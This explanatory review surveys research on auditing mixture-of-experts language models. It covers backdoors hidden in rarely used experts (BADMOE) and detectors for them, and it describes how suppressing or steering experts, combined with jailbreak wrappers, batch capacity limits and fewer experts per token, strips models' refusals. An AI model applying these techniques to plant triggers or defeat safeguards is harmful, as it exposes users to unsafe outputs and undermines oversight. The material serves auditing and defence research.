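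How strongly selections cluster depends on the model. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) contrasts Mixtral, where specialisation by domain is limited, with OLMoE, where routing follows domain and vocabulary more clearly. In *BADMOE*, Wang and colleagues report an OLMoE expert that ran for 4% of tokens in a set of general instructions and 72% in a set of conversations to summarise. By usage, it ranked 55th of the 64 experts in its layer on the instructions and first on the conversations.

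Testers do better to raise coverage with prompts in other languages, formats and subjects, because more text of the same kind adds little. They can check how many new experts each batch reaches. They should also count how many separate prompts reached each expert, because a hundred selections in one long reply are closer to one test than to a hundred.

Experts that one set of prompts rarely uses can be essential to another, so the fact that no test reached an expert is not enough reason to recommend removing it. When Wang and colleagues tried removing little-used experts from OLMoE as a defence, the model's summaries became far worse, and a standard score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 31.6 to 5.9.

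### What full coverage can miss

*BADMOE* shows that a test can run every expert and still miss behaviour that is planted in rarely used experts and tied to a hidden trigger. When Wang and colleagues forced ordinary inputs through the altered experts, the planted response appeared in none of 200 trials on each of three models. They also ran 2,464 ordinary inputs, including code, long documents and 15 languages, through each altered model, and the planted response appeared once in all those runs.

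They then tested whether an auditor with a trusted copy of the original model could detect the change. They report the results as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two altered models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the altered model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

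In Mixtral, the auditor had to tell the planted change from harmless fine-tuning. Differences in the router's scores gave an AUROC of 0.427, and changes in how often the router selected each expert gave 0.494, so a routing log was useless for this purpose. The size of the experts' outputs gave 0.883 and, with a strict threshold, flagged 55% of the test prompts on the altered model and 1% on the harmlessly fine-tuned one. The auditor could also find the two altered experts by ranking the changes, but harmless fine-tuning produced changes about as large, so their size could not be used to tell which model was malicious.

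General methods for finding hidden triggers have improved, but there is little evidence for MoE models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised training examples from a model, then looks for repeated fragments that could be triggers. It rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models it examined that had a hidden tendency to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

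Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be greatest near the trigger. It generally was, and prompts related to the trigger ranked well above where a random order would place them. But the team had deliberately put a few groups of such prompts in the test pool, and none of the suspect models was an MoE model. They also tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of the memorisation it relies on.

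Two other approaches use different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches the weights for tokens that the model handles differently after fine-tuning. Against attackers who had pushed the signal deeper into the network, its first version recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases and its improved version in all 12. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to detect triggered inputs as they arrive. With a simple, well-learned trigger, every method it compared had an AUROC above 0.94. On a harder case, two detectors that relied on internal activity fell close to chance, while the proposed method remained nearly perfect. An auditor who reports a clean scan should therefore name the method and the kinds of trigger it can find.

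### Estimating risk from GPU workload

A detector can also use routing to look for harmful requests instead of altered models. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a regulator who is not allowed to read users' text. The provider records how much work the GPUs do for each expert during the prompt phase and passes on only the totals for each request. The team confirmed on OLMoE that the number of GPU threads launched for an expert rises linearly with the number of tokens sent to it.

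RouteScan converts the totals into shares and adds four statistics per layer, including the fraction of experts used and exp(H) divided by the number of experts. It keeps the features that best separate harmful from benign requests across several collections, then combines them in a weighted sum. The team tested it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, each on two types of GPU. They held out one collection of harmful prompts at a time and trained the detector on the rest. AUROC on the held-out collections ranged from 0.9189 to 0.9985.

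This result is compatible with the small divergences that Siddiky and colleagues measured, because a detector can add up slight differences across hundreds or thousands of experts. Lv and colleagues also made a fairer comparison in one respect, because they built each benign prompt from a harmful one by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing. Style therefore explains less of the difference. But the detector may be responding to the dangerous words themselves, and the pairs don't show how it would treat a benign prompt that contains such words, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The "unseen domains" are separate collections of prompts that may contain similar kinds of harm.

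To test privacy, the team wrote medical prompts based on synthetic clinical notes and trained an attacker to reconstruct the prompts from the GPU totals. The attacker recovered no exact names, dates, conditions or other sensitive details. The team also tried to infer broad facts about the patient. In unfamiliar scenarios, they could still weakly detect whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746. Totals for a whole request seem much safer to share than the token-by-token log that Nuriyev and Kulp decoded, because the totals discard token order. But they still reveal some information, and a stronger attacker might recover more.

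RouteScan finishes its measurement before the model starts its reply, so a harmful request that the model refuses can score as high as one that it answers. A high score is therefore not an audit finding. An audit assesses what the model did, which requires the reply and a judgement of whether the reply was harmful.

AUROC also doesn't indicate where to set the threshold for an alarm. In one test, the team disguised harmful requests with a jailbreak method that the detector had not seen. The AUROC was still 0.954, but the detector classified only 85% of the prompts correctly at the preset threshold. When harmful requests are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, it flags 90 of them along with 4,995 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Such a detector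 could help a provider choose which requests to review, but someone who is allowed to read the text still has to check the model's answers.

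## Testing which experts refusal depends on

Testers use expert suppression to find out which experts a model needs in order to refuse, because they can't determine this from a routing log. They disable some experts, send harmful requests and count the refusals again. The test requires control over the router's scores, so researchers have run it on open models.

In one study, suppressing a dozen experts out of thousands removed almost a quarter of a model's refusals, but in another, suppressing a similar number in the same model had little effect. The results depend largely on how the researchers chose the experts and what they compared them with.

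### How a suppression test works

Testers first rank the experts by a score, such as how much more often the router selects each one for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The ranking is only a guess about which experts refusal depends on. To test it, they lower the router scores of the top-ranked experts far enough that the router never selects them, then count refusals on prompts not used in the ranking.

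When testers suppress an expert, the router still selects k experts, so another expert takes its place. In the earlier example with four experts and k = 2, the router selected experts 2 and 4. If the testers suppress expert 4, expert 1 replaces it with a weight of 0.25, and expert 2's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.75. Any change in behaviour reflects both the loss of expert 4 and the addition of expert 1. Later layers also receive a different hidden state, so they may select different experts.

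In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead set an expert's output to zero and left the routing weights alone, so no other expert replaced it. The results can differ from those of a method that uses a replacement expert if the replacement can do the same job.

The testers need new prompts for the count because a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and some will look important by chance on any few hundred prompts. Prompts from a different collection are even better, since the ranking can also reflect the habits of whoever wrote the first collection.

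Even on new prompts, a fall in refusals means little without controls. Here are invented results for a test that suppresses 20 experts:

| Experts suppressed | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The 20 top-ranked experts | 65 |
| 20 random experts (average of ten sets) | 88 |
| 20 other experts from the same layers | 70 |

Removing the 20 experts chosen by the ranking reduced refusals by 25, while removing random sets of 20 reduced them by about 2. Removing a layer-matched control set, which has the same number of experts from each layer as the targeted set, reduced them by 20. Most of the effect therefore comes from disturbing those particular layers, and only 5 refusals depend on which experts the testers chose within them. Comparing the targeted set only with random sets would overstate the ranking's success.

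Popular experts raise a similar problem because they process more tokens. Suppressing them disrupts more of the computation, whatever their role in refusal. Testers can allow for this by choosing control sets of experts that the router selects about as often as the experts being tested.

A fall in refusals after a targeted cut does not establish that testers found the experts that refusal depends on, because untargeted cuts can also have large effects. *SafeStart* (2026) examined models that use fewer experts per token to save computation, without singling out experts linked to safety. On OLMoE, the attack success rate rose by up to 36 percentage points when the model used half its usual number of experts.

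Finally, because suppressing experts can break a model, testers have to read its replies to harmful requests and confirm that it still handles harmless ones.

### Large effects from a few experts

*SAFEX* used three groups of prompts: harmful requests from public benchmarks, the same requests reworded to get past the model's safeguards, and harmless requests. The researchers looked for experts that the router used heavily for the plain harmful requests but not for the reworded ones. A model refuses the plain versions more often, so they reasoned that these experts may produce the refusals.

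A list of heavily used experts depends partly on which prompts are in the sample. The researchers therefore drew several samples, listed the top experts in each, and kept only those on every list. This is a form of stability selection, a statistical method for discarding findings that appear in only some samples.

| Model | Experts suppressed | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Reworded requests, nothing suppressed |
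|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

*SAFEX* describes the drop in Qwen3's refusal rate as 22%. It is 22.0 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original refusals. In all four models, rewording the requests lowered the refusal rate more than suppressing the experts did.

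The study reports no random or layer-matched control for these figures, and its account of the suppression test doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for the count. The nearest thing to a control is a run without stability selection, in which suppressing 15 experts in Qwen3 lowered the refusal rate by only 7.0 points. This result supports the selection method, as the researchers argue, but it also suggests that a model can lose a dozen or so heavily used experts and still refuse almost as often.

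A more serious weakness is that the method never excludes experts that harmless prompts also use heavily from its list of refusal experts. *SAFEX* found that routing on harmless prompts resembled routing on plain harmful ones, so the list may include experts that the model needs for any plainly worded request. When Zhang and colleagues later applied the method to five models, the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. This drop suggests that the method damaged the models more generally, which probably explains some of the lost refusals.

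Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, made models both more and less safe. They paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and compared which experts the router selected while the model processed each reply. Since both replies follow the same request, its wording cannot explain the difference in which experts were selected. But a one-line apology and a detailed answer differ in more than safety, so some of the experts this comparison identifies may just handle apologies or the subject of the answer.

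SteerMoE suppresses the experts linked to one kind of reply and makes the router select those linked to the other. The reported effects therefore come from both changes, not just suppression. The figures are the share of replies that an automated classifier judged safe, which is not quite a refusal rate.

The largest improvement in the share of safe replies was 20 percentage points, when steering raised Qwen3 from 7% to 27% on harmful requests wrapped in a known jailbreak prompt. The largest fall from steering alone was 41 points, when Mixtral went from 66% to 25% on a set of malicious instructions. Steering Mixtral towards safety on the same instructions raised its share from 66% to 80%. Both changes in Mixtral came from the choice of experts, without any change to its weights.

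Steering and jailbreak prompts were much more harmful together than apart. On 50 requests to gpt-oss-120b, every reply was safe with the jailbreak prompt alone, 90% were safe with steering alone, and none were safe with both. A suppression test that uses only plain requests could miss this kind of weakness.

Fayyaz and colleagues also checked for side effects. Every model they tested still answered 100 harmless requests containing alarming verbs, and the text stayed fluent. However, they rated fluency on replies to harmless requests, so the ratings don't show whether the harmful replies were useful. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, steered models gave replies judged harmful in 47.1% of cases on average, but in only 26.6% once the team discarded garbled text.

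### Ranking experts by use or by influence

Both of these methods rank experts by how often the router selects them. Siddiky and colleagues argue in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* that this measures how much an expert is used, but a suppression test needs to measure how much it influences behaviour. The router may constantly select an expert that has little effect on a given behaviour and rarely select one that is crucial when it runs.

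As an alternative, the researchers used gradients. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and a gradient measures how much the loss changes when one of the model's weights changes slightly. For each expert, they averaged the size of the gradient over the weights that the router uses to score that expert. A high average means that a small change in how the router scores the expert would noticeably alter the model's predictions.

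The calculation used only the prompts, without any replies, so it isn't a measure of refusal. It is a little surprising that the calculation finds experts linked to refusal at all, and the suppression test is the only evidence that it does.

The ranking used the same five models and 1,000 prompts as the study's routing summaries. Both methods ranked experts from largest to smallest excess on harmful prompts. The researchers then counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts from a different collection than those used in the ranking. They labelled the replies by hand as refusals, real answers or degraded text.

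They chose five set sizes for each model, so that the gradient-ranked experts together received roughly 1% to 5% of the router's selections on harmful prompts. That meant 3 to 11 experts in Mixtral and 10 to 57 in Qwen3. With equal numbers of experts, gradient ranking reduced refusals more than frequency ranking in 24 of the 25 comparisons (five sizes in each of five models), and more than the average of ten random sets in all 25.

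The researchers then rebuilt the frequency-ranked and random sets so that they received about the same share of selections as the gradient-ranked ones. The scores were again 24 and 25 out of 25. At the largest size, DeepSeek-MoE lost 23 of its 82 refusals with gradient-ranked sets, 8 with frequency-ranked sets and about 5 on average with random sets.

That left the question of layers. Gradient ranking tended to pick experts deeper in the model, on average 68% of the way through its layers, compared with 51% for frequency ranking. So the researchers built a third set of controls, which took the most frequency-favoured experts from each layer in the same numbers as the gradient-ranked set. Gradient ranking still won 23 of the 25 comparisons and tied the other two. These are the results for the largest sets:

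| Model | Experts suppressed | Refusals before | After, gradient ranking | After, frequency ranking in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 21 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

Four of the five models show a clear difference. The tallies of 24 and 23 out of 25 are weaker evidence than they appear, because the five sets in each model overlap and were all tested on the same 100 prompts. They are closer to five comparisons than to 25. The only loss, with 10 experts in Qwen3, was by three prompts. The layer-matched control didn't equalise the share of selections, so no comparison in the study controls for both layer and share of selections.

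Suppressing more experts did not reliably reduce refusals further. Mixtral refused 9 fewer prompts when the researchers suppressed 5 experts, but only 2 fewer when they suppressed 11. Suppressing the frequency-ranked or random sets made OLMoE refuse more, at every set size. The study's headline result, a 73.53% reduction in refusals, also comes from OLMoE. It is a relative change from a low starting point and amounts to 25 prompts.

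None of the suppressed models produced degraded text, and under gradient ranking they also answered all 100 benign test prompts. The study did not measure general ability, so suppression may have caused less obvious damage.

Gradients aren't the best way to rank experts for every purpose. When Zhang and colleagues compared ways to choose which experts to retrain in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, routing statistics worked better than gradients. But they used a different gradient, which measured how router scores affect the model's loss on refusal text, and they were retraining experts rather than suppressing them. Retraining an expert probably works best when harmful requests are often routed to it, whereas suppression works when the other experts can't replace it.

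### Why the two studies of Qwen3 disagree

*SAFEX* suppressed 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which lowered the refusal rate by 22.0 points. Siddiky and colleagues suppressed 10 experts chosen by frequency in the same model, and refusals fell from 94 to 90 out of 100. Suppressing the layer-matched set lowered them to 93. Suppressing the 57 gradient-ranked experts lowered refusals by only 20, a smaller drop than *SAFEX* reports from suppressing about a fifth as many.

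The starting refusal rates were almost identical, and chance is not a plausible explanation. A model with a true refusal rate of 71.6% would refuse at least 90 of 100 such requests less than once in 10,000 tries. DeepSeek-MoE is another example. *SAFEX* reports a drop of 20.8 points from 5 experts in that model, but the layer-matched frequency sets of 9 to 35 experts never removed more than 6 refusals.

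The studies measured frequency differently. Siddiky and colleagues counted selections on prompt tokens and compared harmful prompts with benign ones. *SAFEX* counted selections during the reply as well, and compared plain requests with reworded ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing in the reply. Because the model writes its refusal in the reply, a ranking based on prompts alone could easily miss the experts that refusal depends on.

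Stability selection also made a large difference. Without it, the drop in *SAFEX* was 7.0 points, close to the 4 points the later study measured. The researchers note that the two procedures selected quite different experts. But the later study averaged over 500 prompts of each kind, which should also have made its ranking more stable, so stability is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

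How a study handles benign prompts may matter more. Siddiky and colleagues subtracted each expert's use on benign prompts from its use on harmful ones, which tends to remove general-purpose experts from the list. Their study, the later of the two, found no degraded replies. *SAFEX* did not subtract benign use, and it measured the refusal rate, which also falls when a model's replies become unreadable. When Zhang and colleagues applied the *SAFEX* method to a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 37.0% of replies to harmful requests counted as harmful, up from 2.0%, but only 18.5% were both harmful and readable. The model's MMLU score fell from 78.4% to 53.6%. So the method does weaken safety, but it also seems to do a good deal of other damage.

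That is the most likely explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. An experiment could disable the 12 experts from *SAFEX* and, separately, a layer-matched set of 12 others, using the later study's prompts and hand-labeling the replies as it did. The original claim would be much better supported if disabling the *SAFEX* experts still removed about 20 refusals and left the replies coherent, while disabling the other 12 removed almost none.

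### Does the router send harmful requests to special experts?

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the router treats safety as a separate task with its own small group of experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with three probes of routing and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

For the first probe, the researchers ran a harmful request through the model twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer, each presented as the model's own reply. In each layer, they found the eight experts with the most routing weight over the whole reply and counted how many appeared in both runs. For comparison, they did the same with refusals of two different requests.

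| Model | Same request, refusal and compliant answer | Different requests, both refusals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 |

Two refusals shared fewer experts than a refusal and a compliant answer did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if refusal had its own route. The difference in shared experts is small in Qwen3, but the divergence between routing weights is clearly different there too, at 0.0135 for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request and 0.3491 for refusals of different requests.

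Next, the team added a prefix to harmless coding and translation requests to make the model refuse them. On average, 7.04 of the 8 leading experts stayed the same for coding requests and 7.68 for translation requests. Coding and translation requests that both carried the prefix shared an average of only 2.93 leading experts.

The last probe matched harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording. For example, a request for plans to ruin a city became a request for plans to build a beautiful one. The divergence within these pairs was 0.1006, compared with about 0.23 between randomly paired requests.

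This last result is the weakest. The paper lists only seven pairs, and some of them change the subject along with the intent. The divergence is also not negligible, at over 40% of that between random requests.

The other probes are more convincing, but they can miss experts that affect refusal. In the first, both runs process the same prompt, so the routing is identical until the reply begins. The comparison therefore can't detect any experts that influence refusal while the model processes the request. Totals over a whole reply can also hide a difference confined to its opening words, which often determine whether the model refuses or answers.

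Even if the probe results are taken at face value, they don't rule out an important role for a few experts. Zhang and colleagues' own retraining experiment supports some concentration of refusal in particular experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model gave detailed harmful answers to 61.5% of requests after they retrained five chosen experts, compared with 8.2% after they retrained five random ones. They do reject the idea that the router sorts requests by whether the model should refuse them.

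### How much refusal a single expert carries

Marbut and colleagues used steering, a technique earlier researchers had developed on dense models, instead of suppressing experts. In steering, the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts is treated as a "refusal direction". Subtracting that direction from the hidden states while the model runs makes it refuse less.

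The first experiment steered each model with a direction taken from the full output of one layer. Attack success rates were between 66% and 94% on gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, with three system prompts each. The second experiment took the direction from the output of a single expert, and its results were compared with the first. For example, if steering with a whole layer succeeds on 90% of requests and steering with one expert succeeds on 70%, the expert recovers 78% of the effect.

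That was the average when the researchers could search different layers for an expert that worked well. When they had to use an expert in the layer that had worked best for whole-layer steering, the average fell to 54%. So the most useful single expert is often outside the layer that is best for whole-layer steering.

The results behind these averages vary widely between models. In the fixed layer, a single expert recovered 95–100% of the effect in OLMoE, 16–69% in gpt-oss-20b and 1–49% in Mixtral. The measure also gives higher scores to models that already answered many harmful requests before steering. With no system prompt, Mixtral answered 46% of harmful requests before steering and 92% with whole-layer steering, so its 49% recovery in that setting is about what it would score without any steering. Averaged over all nine settings, the score without steering would be about 27%, so the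 averages of 78% and 54% overstate how much single experts contribute.

The free search also had an advantage, since it could pick the best of many more candidates. The researchers limited this search to experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, the usual sign of a "safety expert". In screening runs, these experts did better than randomly chosen ones only in gpt-oss-20b. Even there, the apparent specialisation came partly from counting only the top-scoring expert for each token. The four experts selected for each token had nearly equal weights, and most of the concentration disappeared when the researchers counted all four.

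Steering in the fixed layer, with one expert or with all of them, recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect on average without a system prompt, but 43% with the longer of two safety prompts. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that attention, which brings in information from earlier text, handles refusals that follow from instructions in the prompt, while experts handle refusals learned in training. If they are right, suppressing experts in a model without its usual system prompt could overstate how much the deployed service's refusals depend on those experts.

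This experiment shows that an expert's output contains enough information to steer refusal. The model might still refuse just as well without that expert, which a suppression test would check.

### Is refusal concentrated or spread out?

In an earlier paper, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) concluded that no small fixed set of experts explains how Mixtral handles harmful requests. It took about 151 of the model's 256 experts to account for 80% of the routing on an average benign prompt, and 154 on a harmful one. Measured by gradient instead of routing, the figures were 52 and 58. Under both measures, the important experts were mostly the same for the two kinds of prompt.

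The routing analysis used only ten prompts of each kind, which is very little support for a general conclusion. The paper's suppression test is also hard to interpret. Suppressing five experts chosen by frequency cut refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100, and suppressing five chosen by gradient cut them from 34 to 22. Both starting figures describe Mixtral before any suppression, so they should match, but they differ by 10, which is as large as the first effect. The test also had no control that suppressed randomly chosen experts. Benign prompts favoured the suppressed experts too, so any effect didn't come from removing experts that specialise in harmful requests.

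People who say that refusal "sits in a few experts" may mean several things, and the evidence on them differs:

| Claim | Evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a few experts can remove many refusals | *SAFEX* and Siddiky and colleagues both report it | Supported in several models, but the size of the effect and the number of experts are in dispute |
| The router sends harmful requests to separate safety experts | Fayyaz and colleagues argue for it, Zhang and colleagues against it | Doubtful as a general account |
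| Only a few experts take part in refusal | Marbut and colleagues find refusal signals in several layers and outside the experts | Unlikely |

The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. A few experts may be hard to replace even though many parts of the model contribute to a refusal. When an expert is suppressed, the router always sends its tokens to substitutes. If a substitute is poorly suited to a token, the refusal may fail because of what the substitute does.

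The claims about routing are harder to reconcile. SteerMoE can rank experts by small differences in how often they are used, so it can work even if routing mostly follows topic. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the router normally uses a separate safety route, which weakens the case for one. On present evidence, Zhang and colleagues have the better argument about what routers do, but an auditor can learn little from it about how many refusals a given model would lose.

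Published results conflict on how much suppressing a few experts reduces refusal. *SAFEX* reports that suppressing 2 experts in Mixtral lowered its refusal rate by 19.6 points. Siddiky and colleagues removed at most 9 refusals out of 100 from Mixtral using gradient-ranked sets of 3 to 11 experts. Differences in prompts, ranking and scoring may explain the gap. Until someone runs both methods under the same conditions, an auditor shouldn't quote either figure as a property of the model.

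### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an audit suppresses 20 experts and refusals fall from 92 to 70 out of 100 on new prompts. Suppressing each of ten comparison sets, drawn from the same layers and selected by the router about as often, leaves between 88 and 93 refusals. The replies that replace refusals are coherent, and the model still answers harmless requests. The auditor can then say that refusals on this kind of request depend more on those 20 experts than on comparable ones, under the serving configuration and system prompt tested.

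The auditor can't say that the 20 experts contain the model's refusal behaviour, since the model still refused 70 times without them. Some of the 20 may be irrelevant, and removing a different set might reduce refusals more. Without the controls, the result would support only the claim that the model refuses less when it loses some of its experts, and removing any 20 might have that effect.

A null result needs more caution, because it applies only to the method used to choose experts and the set sizes tested. An auditor who tested OLMoE with frequency-ranked experts alone would have seen refusals rise after suppression and might have concluded that its safeguards were robust. Suppressing the gradient-ranked set cut refusals from 34 to 9 on the same prompts. With Mixtral, an auditor who tested only the largest set would have missed most of the effect, which is a reason to try several sizes.

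A null result also depends on the number and type of prompts. With 100 requests, a difference of three or four refusals is too small to interpret. gpt-oss-120b stayed 90% safe under steering alone and fully safe under a jailbreak prompt alone, but failed on every request when the two were combined. An auditor who finds no effect on plain requests should repeat the test with adversarial ones before reporting that refusal does not depend on a few experts.

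## How serving settings, compression and safety fixes change the results

Hosts and developers can accidentally alter a model's refusals, which suppression tests do on purpose. The same weights may refuse a harmful request under one serving configuration and answer it under another, so a test result holds only for the configuration the testers used. Batching is the hardest serving setting for a user to notice, because one customer's answer can depend on other customers' requests.

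### Expert capacity

A server processes many requests together because it can then read an expert's weights from memory once for the whole batch. Trouble starts when too many tokens in the batch select the same expert. Some MoE software therefore limits expert capacity. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for the number of tokens an expert can accept:

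B_e = round(kCBT / n)

B is the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, n the number of experts in the layer and k the number of experts per token. The batch involves kBT expert selections, so an even split would give each expert kBT/n. C sets how far the limit is above or below that share.

Suppose a batch has 8 requests of 12 tokens each, and the model selects 2 of 8 experts for each token. The 96 tokens produce 192 selections, an even share is 24 per expert, and B_e is 24C. With C = 1.6, each expert accepts up to 38 tokens. If the model selects expert 3 for 45 tokens, seven of them have to skip it or go to a different expert. A common rule fills each expert's places in batch order, so a request is more likely to lose its expert near the end of the batch than near the front.

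The limit can't affect anyone if B_e is at least BT, which requires C to be at least n/k. That minimum is 4 in this example and 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts.

Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that other requests in a batch can change a model's answer. They added a capacity limit to Mixtral and got it to answer "1+1=" with 1 instead of 2 by controlling the rest of the batch. The error appeared when each expert could accept 0.2 or 0.4 of the batch's tokens, but not at 0.5 or above. They acknowledge that this was a toy setting. They chose all seven of the other requests and placed the target last, and the model originally gave the correct token a probability of only 25.9%, against about 20% for the wrong one. Default Mixtral has no capacity limit and was unaffected. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it does not measure how often it would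 turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Whether a hosted model has such a limit depends on the serving software. Even without one, one customer's text can affect another's route if the host uses either of two newer serving methods described in *SafeStart*. One redirects tokens to experts whose weights the batch is already reading, and the other caps the number of different experts a batch may use. Auditors should therefore ask whether routing depends on anything outside the request, as well as whether the host limits expert capacity. If the host doesn't know, it can run the same request in two differently ordered batches and compare the answers, a check that Hayes and colleagues suggest for sensitive queries.

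### Reproducing a finding from another batch

Batching can change an answer even when every token gets the experts it selected. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result, and a different batch size can change that order on a GPU. If a computer rounded to whole numbers after each step, 0.4 + 0.4 + 10 would come to 11 when added from the left and 10 when added from the right. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they may still change which token the model picks when two candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token. In an MoE model, they could also change which expert is selected when two router scores are almost tied.

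Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested how batching affects a model's output, using one fixed prompt. Each model ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so random sampling played no part. In the first sweep, the dense Qwen3-8B produced 2 distinct completions and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced 4. The MoE model's completions also diverged sooner, at token 13, compared with token 58 for the dense model.

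That apparent evidence that MoE models are less stable did not hold up when Verma repeated the sweep five times. The counts were then 1 and 2. A larger dense model, Qwen3-14B, also produced 2, while the MoE model gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. The models differ in size and family, and Verma did not log their routing, so it is unclear whether changes in which experts were used caused any of the differences.

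Serving settings can change a model's wording without changing the outcome. In another of Verma's experiments, reusing cached computation for shared text changed 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics questions, but average accuracy moved by only 0.1 percentage points. About 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right. Refusals may be less stable than mathematics answers. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which jailbreak success rates differed by 8.9 points between serving programs running identical weights.

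If a red team reports a harmful answer and a second team gets a refusal from the same prompt, the original finding may still be correct. Likewise, a single refusal after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked. The second team should repeat the prompt, both alone and among other traffic, and report how often the harmful answer appears. The section on scoring covers how many repeats this takes. The first team can help by saving the exact prompt, the model revision, the serving program and its version, the precision, the cache settings and, if it controls the server, the contents of the batch. A customer using an API can rarely record more than the prompt and the time.

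Exact replay matters for explaining a single transcript. A refusal rate only needs to be stable overall, and the evidence for that is more reassuring. *SafeStart* reran seven unmodified MoE models four times with 472 harmful requests in shuffled order, presented in three ways. Across the resulting 84 comparisons, the attack success rate never moved by more than 2.75 points. On a test of that size, a 2-point shift after a change in settings could easily be noise.

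### Fewer experts per token

The main experiment in *SafeStart* provides the best evidence on how a serving setting affects refusal. Hosts can speed up a model by lowering k, the number of experts it uses for each token, which takes one line of configuration in the serving program vLLM. The researchers lowered k to about two-thirds of each model's usual value and sent the 472 requests inside a published jailbreak wrapper that tells the model not to refuse.

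| Model | Experts per token | Change in ASR (points) | Rescales the remaining weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 to 3 | +18.4 | No |
| OLMoE | 8 to 6 | +9.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 to 4 | +6.6 | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 to 4 | No significant change | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 to 3 | No significant change | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 to 4 | Fell | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 to 6 | Fell | Yes |

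The share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Measured with human labels, the rise was 13.6 points instead of 18.4, which is still large. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points in the three models that became less safe, so a host that checked only accuracy would have had little warning.

The last column suggests that part of the explanation is whether a model rescales the weights of its selected experts to a fixed total, usually 1. In the four-expert example from the first section, softmax over all the experts gave the two selected ones weights of 0.57 and 0.21. If a host drops the weaker expert, a model that rescales gives the remaining one the full total. A model that doesn't rescale leaves it at 0.57, so the routed experts' total weight falls from 0.78 to 0.57. None of the three models that became less safe rescales. But neither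 do DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, which the researchers added later, and they showed no significant rise. Rescaling therefore can't be the full explanation, and an auditor can't check for it instead of testing the model.

Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how the host reduces the number of active experts. A method that adds experts until their combined weight passes a threshold raised ASR by up to 30.1 points, with a larger drop in accuracy.

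Most of the damage arose while the model processed the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. The researchers therefore propose running the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then the reduced number. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts throughout raised ASR by 5.8 to 21.4 points in the three affected models, compared with 0.6 to 2.6 points for the proposed method. The proposed method kept at least 85% of the speedup at batch sizes of 8 and 32.

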